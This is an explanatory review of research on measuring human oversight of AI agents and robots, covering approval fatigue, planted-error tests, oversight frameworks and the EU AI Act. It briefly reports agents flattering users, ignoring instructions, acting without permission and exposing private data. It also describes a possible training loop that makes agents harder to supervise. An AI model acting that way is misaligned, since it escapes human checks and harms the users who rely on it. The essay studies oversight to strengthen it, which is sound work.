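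Experiments like these show whether people catch planted errors, but not how they supervise in their ordinary work. Park and colleagues watched their 19 developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. They also analysed 102 Reddit discussions containing 12,912 comments. Developers treated reviewing finished work as a separate stage from monitoring the agent while it runs. In the first 30 discussions, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing and 73 about monitoring.

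People may be more inclined to write about reviewing, so those counts don't show how developers divide their time. But they suggest that a researcher who studied only live monitoring would miss much of the work. Developers also supervised in ways that the usual measures miss. Some wrote detailed plans to avoid having to watch, so a developer who never interrupts her agent may have done most of her supervising before it started. Others had one agent check another's code, or turned a correction they kept repeating into an automatic check.

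This study can show what supervision involves, but not which habits improve it, because the researchers didn't measure how well the developers supervised. They also showed the developers Sheridan's five functions before the developers drew their diagrams, which may explain some of the resemblance to his scheme.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent behaving in a way its user hadn't expected. They sorted these into 23 categories of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, continuing without making progress, or acting without permission. They then surveyed 73 regular users of agents.

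At the start of the survey, participants had to recall a failure they had experienced. Only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants later read short scenarios, each category turned out to be one that at least some of them had experienced. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Neither the number of recalled failures in a category nor the number of Reddit posts about it was clearly correlated with how many people had experienced it (−0.06 and 0.03).

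Supervisors who are asked an open question about what goes wrong will therefore probably give a short, unrepresentative list. Reddit posts are useful for finding out what kinds of failure exist, but scenarios are better for estimating how common they are. Even the scenarios give only rough estimates, because 14 to 17 people rated each category. One of 14 people had seen an agent expose private information, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%.

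Participants also tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (correlation −0.61). If they are right, the survey probably undercounts serious failures the most, because people can't report what they never saw. But the ratings are opinions about written scenarios. To find out whether people miss serious failures more often, researchers would have to plant both serious and trivial ones in real work.

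### What approval and interruption rates mean

Companies that make agents can record what millions of people do, without relying on memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at that time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run with no approvals at all in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.)

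Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users no longer approving every step but intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, emphasized that they intervene only slightly more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because interruptions nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without one.

The rise does not prove that experienced users supervise more closely. New users can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, so their objections appear as refusals rather than interruptions. The rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, 9% per turn would be a slightly lower rate per minute than the beginners' 5%. People who dislike the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, in which case the experienced group would have differed from other beginners from the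 start.

People also interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had its own model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the person interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. Logs on this scale are excellent evidence of what people do, but they don't show whether an interruption was needed or how many errors passed without one.

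Approval rates are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many are clicking without reading. They may be, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and two developers each refuse 3% of the safe ones. The first also refuses 90% of the dangerous commands and the second only 3%, yet their approval rates are 96.9% and 97.0%. If the agent improves, both rates may rise although neither developer has changed how they review commands.

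Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more carefully. That seems likely, but a plan also gives people more to disagree about. Someone can reject a safe plan because she would rather do the work another way.

When a person approves all of an agent's requests, the agent may be behaving well or the person may not be paying attention. To tell which, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each person's session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, which blocks risky actions without asking the user, stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to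 89.6%.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, though it comes from a company with a product to promote. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where destroying a database would do them no harm, and they might have read more carefully on their own computers. The trial also counted the dangerous commands people stopped but not the safe ones they refused, so their sensitivity can't be calculated.

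Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the researchers placed that command at random in the session, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

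If planting errors isn't practical, an employer can have an independent reviewer check a sample of approved actions later. Because dangerous commands are rare, the sample should concentrate on actions that delete, publish or send something.

Comparing products by how often they interrupt people is also misleading. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says that about 7% of chats in its automatic-review mode interrupt the user at least once. In that mode, many commands never need a review, and an automatic check deals with most of the rest. The figure therefore depends at least as much on the design of the software as on the people using it.

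### Does approving everything wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person like Priya has to do her own work while checking the agent, which produces text faster than she can read it. Most of its requests are harmless, so she learns to approve them quickly. She also writes less code herself and slowly loses the skill she needs to judge the agent's code, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

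Unlike the machines Bainbridge described, software agents can be trained on their supervisors' approvals. If the company that makes an agent treats approvals as a sign of success, careless approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries during training, which would make the next version harder to supervise.

The argument is plausible, and there is some evidence for its separate steps, but nobody has followed the same people through all of them. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and have not observed it. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and people have to keep track of a long plan. In the experiment with silent defects, people who often used agents were neither better nor worse at fixing defects than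 people who rarely did, which is weak evidence against both sides. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Anthropic replies that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. If answering 50 requests makes people careless, asking them only about the few actions that could do serious harm should help. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant confirmation won't keep people safe, but points out that the automatic check still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting which actions need approval and grouping related ones for review, but they think better software won't be enough without breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

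The case for fewer approvals depends on whether people keep paying attention once the requests stop. Blocking most dangerous commands also makes the rest harder to notice, because people are worst at detecting rare signals. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the check blocks 89% of those, only about one in 9,000 of the commands that run is dangerous. The best test would be to randomly assign developers to approve everything, approve only irreversible actions, or approve nothing and interrupt when they like. Researchers would plant the same errors in all three groups' work over several weeks and count how many each group caught before they did harm.

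In the meantime, employers can look for signs of fatigue in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and checking whether people review faster while approving just as much, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work just to score well. If Priya's employer judged her by how long she spent on each review, she could improve her score by leaving the window open without reading it.

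## What complete evaluation frameworks include and leave out

An employer who wants to evaluate Priya or the robot operator can choose from dozens of measures, but none covers everything a supervisor does. Several groups have therefore published frameworks that list what an evaluation should include. Some help measure the supervisor, while others are mainly useful for checking her equipment or the documents that describe her job.

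### Measuring the person, the machine and the team

Pina and colleagues recommend taking at least one measure from each of five classes: results, the machine, the person's behaviour, the states behind that behaviour, and collaboration. For our operator, these measures might be collisions, the robots' rate of misjudged crossings, her reaction time, her answers to a freeze probe, and her trust in the robots.

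One of their laboratory's experiments shows why a mixture of measures helps. People used a computer tool to plan low-cost routes across the surface of the Moon or a planet. When the tool did more of the planning, they made fewer errors and finished about 1.3 minutes sooner, but they also answered fewer questions about the task correctly. Measuring only routes and times would have missed this drawback of the extra automation.

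In a second experiment, most of the best performers under normal conditions had a map showing elevation. When the researchers told people that the tool's cost estimates were wrong, those whose map showed areas of equal cost did better. The second result matters more for choosing a supervisor's display, because supervisors are needed most when the automation is unreliable.

Pina and colleagues are inconsistent about how many classes an evaluation needs. Their summary recommends all five, but their conclusions suggest a minimum of three, leaving out collaboration and the machine's behaviour. None of the experiments they reviewed had measured either, so they couldn't tell whether measuring them would have helped. Using all five is a sensible precaution, but they haven't shown it is necessary.

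In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), Wojton, Vickers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, propose evaluating the team as well as its members. In their example, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. All three could do their jobs well and still leave the most seriously injured person waiting if nobody coordinated the order of rescue.

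One evaluation framework separates capability (what each can do beforehand), interaction (how they work during the mission) and performance (what results) for the human, the machine and the team. Its lists include mental models, situation awareness, attention allocation and intervention. Its measures are meant to be quantitative and, if possible, objective, but much of the framework consists of concepts. For instance, it defines a "joint world model" as the extent to which team members have compatible knowledge, without giving a scale for compatibility.

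### What a supervisor needs in order to succeed

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arguing that a person must have four things to supervise well. She needs causal power, such as a working stop button, and epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. She also needs self-control, the ability to carry out her decisions, and fitting intentions, which here means wanting to prevent harm.

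Sterz and colleagues consider all four necessary, so more of one can't make up for a lack of another. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, but the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Knowing more about the vehicles wouldn't prevent that. Their account is philosophical and doesn't include a test for how much knowledge or self-control is enough.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing an oversight arrangement. It covers the task, the AI system, the people and their authority, the information they receive, and what they can do about a problem. They say monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. For example, if our operator's screen didn't show the van, training her to look more carefully wouldn't help.

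They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. Discovering this before anything goes wrong is useful, but a completed template doesn't show whether either person can spot a bad decision.

Evaluation of military AI agents has a similar gap. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices for their underlying assumptions. One, which they call supervisability, is that a person can supervise the system. This requires an operator to know the system's current state, likely next actions and limits. She also needs the authority and time to intervene, and a manageable number of systems to watch.

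Richard and colleagues don't propose a test of supervisability, and they call the lack of one the largest gap they found. Such a test would require experiments with people, which were outside their review. It would also require a stable record of the agent's performance, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an operator trusts the agent too much or too little.

Such a record is hard to keep for an agent that stores memories, because its behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. A researcher might record the software version with an operator's questionnaire answers for the robots, but that would not be enough for this kind of agent. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of military operations across shifts and mixes its own inferences with its observations. An officer starting a shift could describe the display perfectly without knowing which parts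 the system had inferred.

In June 2026 the US Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, its new system of AI agents for commanders. Richard and colleagues argue that until criteria for supervisability exist, promises of human oversight are based on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that she is supervising.

### What European law requires

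Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

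These are requirements for the system, not for the supervisor's performance. An inspector could check them by reading the manual and pressing the stop button, without watching anyone supervise. For robot 4, the inspector should press the button while the robot is in the road, because stopping there may not be safe. The word "effectively" arguably calls for tests with people, since an accurate manual can still confuse its readers, but the article doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

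Its only numerical requirement is that, for some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There can be exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If they make the same mistakes because the two faces look alike, the second check adds almost nothing.

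These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the rules, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act, a system that meets an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply, so a future standard could in principle include a test of supervisors. Only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management.

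Article 14 may never apply directly to the delivery robots. *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, a report from the British technology-law society SCL, explains that the amendments remove products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation from the Act's direct application. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules.

### Concepts without measures

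The table shows which of the four parts of supervision each framework covers. "Measure" means that the framework includes a way to get a score or count for that part, and "concept" means that it names the part, or something close to it, but includes no way to measure it. Situation awareness counts towards prediction because it includes projecting what will happen next.

| Framework | Representation | Prediction | Attention | Intervention | What an evaluator mainly examines |
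|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pina and colleagues | Measure | Measure | Measure | Measure | Person, machine and results |
| Wojton and colleagues | Concept | Concept | Concept | Concept | Person, machine and team |
| Sterz and colleagues | Concept | Concept | Concept | Concept | Person and working conditions |
| Gaube and colleagues | Concept | Concept | Concept | Concept | Description of the arrangement |
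| Richard and colleagues | Concept | Concept | Concept | Measure | Machine |
| Article 14 | Concept | Nothing | Concept | Concept | Equipment and instructions |

These frameworks cover prediction least. Even Pina and colleagues have no separate class for forecasts of when the machine will fail, and the situation-awareness tools they list measure awareness of the whole scene. An evaluator could complete an evaluation under any of these frameworks without learning whether our operator expects robot 4 to roll out from behind the van.

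The one measure from Richard and colleagues is a count of the recommendations that operators reject, along with the operators' reasons. The reasons should help, but the count, like the approval rates for coding agents, is hard to interpret unless the recommendations include some that the evaluator knows are bad.

Hora de Carvalho criticises an earlier framework by Stowers and colleagues for naming trust and situation awareness without defining how to measure them. He proposes a hypothetical benchmark with explicit formulas. He believes it could have revealed the communication problems between pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX, because it accounts for how many automated systems an aircraft has and how the displays represent them. The benchmark might have exposed a gap in the cockpit design, but it is easier to choose the right measure after an accident. It also wouldn't show what any particular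 pilot understood.

A framework of concepts can be useful because robots, aircraft and coding agents need different questions, and a single fixed test would suit few of them. But two evaluators could follow the same framework, choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions about the same operator.

### Is another measure worth the cost?

Collecting every measure would be expensive and would disturb the supervisor. Pina and colleagues list criteria for choosing among measures, including the time and money each one takes, its validity, how much it disturbs the task, and what it adds to the measures already chosen. They planned to develop these criteria into a cost-benefit method in the next stage of their project.

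One way to value a measure is to estimate how often it would lead to a better decision. Suppose our operator's employer knows that operators miss too many failures and has to choose between training and a new screen layout. The wrong choice would waste $20,000, and the employer currently has a 50% chance of making it. If a $3,000 eye-tracking study would cut that chance to 30%, it would save $4,000 on average and be worth doing. A second workload questionnaire might cost only $200, but it wouldn't be worth doing if it cut the chance only to 49.5%, because it would save just $100 on average.

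The chances in such a calculation are guesses, but writing them down makes people say how the result would change their decision. If the employer would buy the new layout whatever the eye tracker showed, the study has no value for this decision.

Pina and colleagues found several cases where a second measure added little. In an experiment on audio alerts for people supervising drones, two workload measures led to the same conclusion. Adding reaction times to error counts was more helpful, because nobody missed an alert about a late arrival and error counts alone couldn't show which alert was better.

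Averaging two measures with equally large, unrelated errors reduces the typical error by about 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is less than 3%. Two questionnaires completed by the same tired operator will probably share many of their errors.

A correlation between two measures doesn't by itself make one of them redundant. They may agree because both are accurate, and that agreement is evidence of validity. Pina and colleagues warn that measuring the same thing twice increases the risk of a false positive. Any extra significance test can increase that risk, but the increase is larger when the measures are unrelated. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, two independent tests have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive, while two perfectly correlated tests still have only a 5% chance.

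A measure can also miss the effort of people who do the job differently. In the route-planning experiment, the researchers recorded how long people spent modifying a route, because 26 participants worked that way. The other eight created several routes and compared them, so the measure missed much of their effort. Similarly, timing how long our operator looks at each video could miss much of the operator's effort if they rely on the map.

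### Averages and minimums

An employer that has measured all four parts may want to combine them into one score. Suppose Omar and Petra each take a test with 20 staged failures, and tests of what they know, predict and attend to.

| Part | What the score means | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Questions about the robots' limits answered correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Prediction | Recorded crossings predicted correctly | 90% | 75% |
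| Attention | Risky crossings checked in time | 93% | 77% |
| Intervention | Staged failures stopped in time | 50% | 80% |
| Average | | 82% | 78% |

Omar has the higher average, but he lets half the failures happen. If the employer requires at least 70% on each part, Petra passes and Omar doesn't.

The employer could give intervention more weight. Petra moves ahead of Omar if intervention counts for more than about 34% of the total and the other three parts share the rest equally. But someone with a serious weakness could still get a high total. If intervention counted for 40%, a person who scored 100% on the other three parts but stopped only half of the failures would get 80%, ahead of Petra's 78%. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root penalises weak parts more than averaging does, but Omar would still lead by 79% to 78%.

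Adding measures of one skill can unintentionally increase its weight in the overall score. If an employer averages three measures of attention with one of intervention, attention makes up 75% of the score. Percentages also aren't directly comparable across tests. If half of the recorded crossings were failures, someone guessing on the prediction test would score about 50%, whereas an operator who did nothing would score zero on intervention.

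A profile reports each part separately, which avoids these problems and shows what kind of help each person needs. It also fits the argument by Sterz and colleagues that a supervisor can't make up for lacking one necessary condition by meeting another. A minimum for stopping failures is easier to defend than one for knowledge, because stopping failures is the purpose of the job. A minimum for knowledge makes sense mainly for the few facts that are relevant to collisions.

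Minimums also make it more likely that an adequate operator will fail by bad luck. If she has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, she has only a 66% chance of passing them all. Twenty staged failures are also too few to settle Omar's case, because the 95% confidence interval for his result runs from 27% to 73%. The employer should test him again before deciding that he can't do the job.

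### Satisfying a measure without supervising

An evaluation can also go wrong because people learn to satisfy a proxy, an easily recorded measure that stands in for supervision. For example, a car can detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but the driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

Adding a check on the driver's eyes wouldn't solve the problem. The Volvo test-track crashes showed that both checks could be perfectly accurate and still miss drivers who were waiting for the car to brake.

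If her employer counted how often she opened each robot's video, our operator could inflate the count as easily as Priya could inflate her review times. The employer could occasionally stage failures and check whether operators with high counts caught more of them. If they didn't, the employer would have little reason to keep counting.

### Staffing, authority and incentives

Even a complete profile of the operator would leave out the organisation she works in. Suppose she has eight seconds to stop a robot at a crossing, but must first phone a manager, which takes 20 seconds. She will stop the robot too late, however well she understands the system, predicts what it will do and pays attention. More training wouldn't help, but giving her the authority to stop the robot without calling would.

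The AI Act separately requires that companies using high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. An evaluator can check some of this without testing the supervisor, by reading her job description, timing approvals and counting the robots she watches at the busiest time of day.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend looking beyond the person who supervises in real time. They describe a systemic layer, where developers and others look for patterns and fix their causes, and a compliance layer, where staff enforce laws and contracts. For the robots, an engineer might notice many near misses beside parked vans and change the software. An evaluator could record how many of the operators' reports led to such a change and how long each change took, because even excellent operators would keep meeting the same problem if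 the company ignored every report.

Incentives can affect an operator's score. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. In the earlier example, the operator should stop 86% of failures if a missed failure costs the company 100 times as much as a needless stop. But if the company takes $5 from her bonus for each needless stop and $50 for each missed failure, she loses the least pay by stopping 49% of failures.

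Omar stopped 50% of the failures, and he may have been responding to his bonus. Gaube and colleagues point out that organisations can scapegoat individual overseers for failures that began elsewhere, and a low score would make that easier. Before sending Omar for training, the employer could suspend the deductions from his bonus and repeat the test with different failures of similar difficulty. If he then stopped 17 of the 20, the employer should change the bonus first.
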